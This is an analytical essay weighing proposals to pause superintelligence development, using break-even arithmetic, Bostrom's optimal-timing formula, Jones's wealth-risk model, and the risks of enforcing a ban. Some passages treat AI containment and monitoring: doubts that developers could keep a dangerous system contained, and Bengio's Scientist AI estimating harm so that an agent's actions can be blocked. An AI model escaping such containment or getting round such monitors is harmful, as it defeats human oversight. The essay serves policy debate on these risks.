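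Supporters of a halt think Amodei's November outline is too weak. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said the outline's waiting periods would still let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that officials cannot safely judge models one at a time, because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Their argument also applies to part of the Sanders-Casar bill, because after the pause the new department would have to make the same judgements about every advanced system short of superintelligence.

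### Amodei's three reasons

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. The concern about authoritarian states would not be a reason to continue if every country agreed to stop and inspectors could confirm that they had.

The first reason would then mostly disappear. China couldn't get ahead in building AI if nobody was building it, although the United States might still worry about a secret project. Amodei has accepted something like this. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a March 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Amodei as saying he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. It adds that Hassabis would support a pause if he knew that other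 countries and companies were also pausing. These statements don't commit either man to much while no such deal is available.

The second reason would still apply, because a worldwide halt would delay the benefits for everyone. The third would too, but it is a weak argument against waiting. If developers can build AI safely now, they can probably build it more safely after another five years of research, provided that researchers can still learn enough from existing models. With no rivals to beat, developers could wait without falling behind. The decision would then depend on how much safety each year of delay adds and how much people lose by waiting.

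### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Suppose AI would prevent every one of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then cost 60 million lives, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Extinction would cost all 8 billion. If we count only people now alive, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 9.25 percent. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because AI would save those 60 million only if it didn't kill everyone.)

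| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |
| Half | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |
| One in ten | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |

Suppose that AI would prevent every death and that a two-year pause would halve the risk of extinction. About 1.5 percent of the world's population would die during the pause. If the risk is 10 percent, the pause lowers it by 5 percentage points and is clearly worthwhile. If the risk is only 1 percent, the pause lowers it by half a point and causes more expected deaths than it prevents. So two people who agree about the benefits of AI and the value of safety research can still reasonably disagree about a pause if they estimate the risk differently.

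Suppose we also count future generations, and that for every person now alive, 99 more would be born if humanity survived. Extinction would then mean losing 100 times as many lives, while a year's delay would still mean losing 60 million. The cut in extinction risk needed to justify that delay falls to 0.0075 percentage points, or about 1 in 13,000, so almost any useful safety work would justify waiting.

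Even then, waiting forever could be a mistake, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed such background risks against the risk from superintelligence. Suppose the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, superintelligence would remove it, and safety research cuts the remaining AI risk by a tenth each year. Waiting then makes sense until the AI risk falls to about 1 percent. Below that, a year of research removes less risk than a year of waiting adds. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish people should be willing to gamble more, since they may not live to see a safer launch.

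### Bostrom's risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book helped make superintelligence a serious subject and stressed the danger to future generations. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people alive today and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die of the disease without it.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it now would increase life expectancy as long as

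(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97 percent. This calculation assumes that the alternative is never to build superintelligence. The benefit also has to be enormous. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. His formula for the best delay is

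t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk if we launched today, and r measures how fast that risk falls. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. He sets these at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
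| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays mostly come when research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the necessary work is soon done.

Bostrom's estimate of the death rate while people wait is too high for a short pause. He uses 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, which is more than three times the real rate of about 0.75 percent, because most people who have 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. If the risk of catastrophe falls by 10 percent a year, his formula implies launching once it reaches 19 percent. With the real death rate, people should wait until it reaches about 6 percent.

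In a more detailed model, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because researchers can then study that system directly. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth": moving quickly towards that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

Scher and colleagues want the pause to begin before anyone trains such a system. They argue that once it exists, governments would have to control every computer that could run it, as well as every computer that could train another. Under Bostrom's plan, developers would have to keep a very dangerous system contained while they study it. The attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to doubt that they could.

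In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom is more cautious than this suggests. He says his models don't by themselves support any policy. In a preface to the online version, he adds that he left out the interests of future generations, which matter when deciding what would be best overall. Including them can reverse the answer, as the break-even calculation shows.

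### Wealth against survival

AI could also make people richer, but greater wealth justifies much less risk than longer life does. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers how long to keep running an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

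Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. Suppose also that people now value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI then brings a gain worth 10 percent of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6 percent, so people should continue. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

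How soon they get there depends on their preferences. With logarithmic preferences, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 a year improves life as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. With more risk-averse preferences, each doubling might be worth half as much as the one before.

| Preferences | Run the AI for | Consumption grows to | Total extinction risk accepted |
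| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every doubling is worth the same | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Each doubling is worth half the last | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

In this example, people with the second kind of preferences would never accept a one-off risk above 14 percent to become richer, because even unlimited consumption would make their lives only a sixth better.

If AI doubled everyone's remaining years but added nothing to their incomes, people who wanted as many years as possible on average would accept a one-off risk of death of up to 50 percent, whatever their preferences about money. Jones also found that the acceptable risk is much higher if AI reduces ordinary deaths. But as Bostrom acknowledges, few people would take a 50 percent risk of death to double the years they have left. The argument for taking a large risk therefore relies mostly on medicine, where the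 predicted gains are still unconfirmed.

### Keeping the tools without superintelligence

We may not need superintelligence to get some of those medical gains. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, says in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that developers can build "controllable AI tools" for science and medicine. Aguirre wants governments to license AI companies and halt recursive self-improvement.

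One way to do this is to build specialised AI such as AlphaFold. Another is to build AI with broad knowledge that doesn't act on its own. Yoshua Bengio proposed such a system, "Scientist AI", in 2025. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. If asked whether a new drug will damage the liver, it might put the chance at 30 percent and explain why. It could also check other AI systems by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause serious harm, so that a developer could block the action if the estimate was too high.

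A Scientist AI would probably deliver only part of what Amodei predicts, because his forecast relies on AI that designs and runs experiments by itself. If it sped up discovery tenfold but left testing as slow as before, as in the earlier two-stage example, a century of medical progress would take about 55 years, rather than the 5 to 10 Amodei hopes for.

Even partial gains would reduce the harm of waiting for superintelligence. If these tools prevented half of all deaths, each year of delay would mean at most 30 million deaths instead of 60 million. Bostrom gives a more extreme example. If we knew that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would harm us less than waiting ten years would now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AI takes several decades to become superintelligent.

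It may be hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which action would earn the most money, carry out its answer, and ask again. A short program could automate this. Companies would have a strong reason to write that program, since customers pay for agents that finish whole jobs. A government that wanted only tools would have to police how people use them as well as how developers train them.

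MIRI's draft agreement lets its technical body exempt medical AI and other safe uses from the training limits, though the United States and China can each veto an exemption. A model trained only on proteins might qualify easily. A Scientist AI with broad knowledge would be harder to approve, because it would have many of the abilities that the limits are meant to prevent.

### How a ban could go wrong

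A ban could stop careful developers while careless ones continue. Bostrom warns that work might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. If governments exempted national security, work might move to the military, where the public would see less of it. MIRI's draft agreement would bind governments too, but Scher and colleagues admit that leaders who suspected a secret foreign project might end the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

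Existing chips make secret projects easier. A government that hid 5,000 H100s and ran them at half their top speed could perform ten times the permitted number of training operations in about seven weeks. Scher and colleagues therefore want members to find existing chips as well as track new ones. They considered having members dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI.

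A ban could also make later progress more sudden. If governments stopped large training runs but researchers kept improving algorithms at the present rate, the same chips would be 243 times as effective after five years. Developers could then train far more capable models as soon as the ban ended. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it would require governments to monitor what scientists work on. A narrower ban would be less intrusive but would allow a larger jump in capabilities when it ended.

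The powers needed to enforce a ban could be dangerous too. Governments would monitor researchers, restrict private computing and let foreign inspectors into data centres. Bostrom worries that this could lead towards totalitarian rule. Scher and colleagues at MIRI reply that the present path is worse, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. The argument is odd coming from MIRI, which expects that nobody will be able to control one, but it may persuade readers who are more optimistic about alignment. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is very small, though, could easily see permanent surveillance as the greater danger.

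A temporary pause might also never end, because officials could always find a reason to extend it. Bostrom sees less danger of this when a leading company uses its head start to pause for more safety work, because the pause ends once a rival catches up. But today's leads last only a few months. He also suggests that if American and Chinese developers were equally advanced, their governments could suspend the largest training runs for a fixed period.

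Inspectors could check a complete stop more easily than a slowdown, since an idle data centre uses much less electricity. MIRI's plan gives up much of this advantage by letting the chips keep running existing models. A fixed pause would need less intrusive inspections, but it would probably be too short to satisfy MIRI. Also, if governments paused too early and learned little, people might refuse to stop again when the danger was closer.
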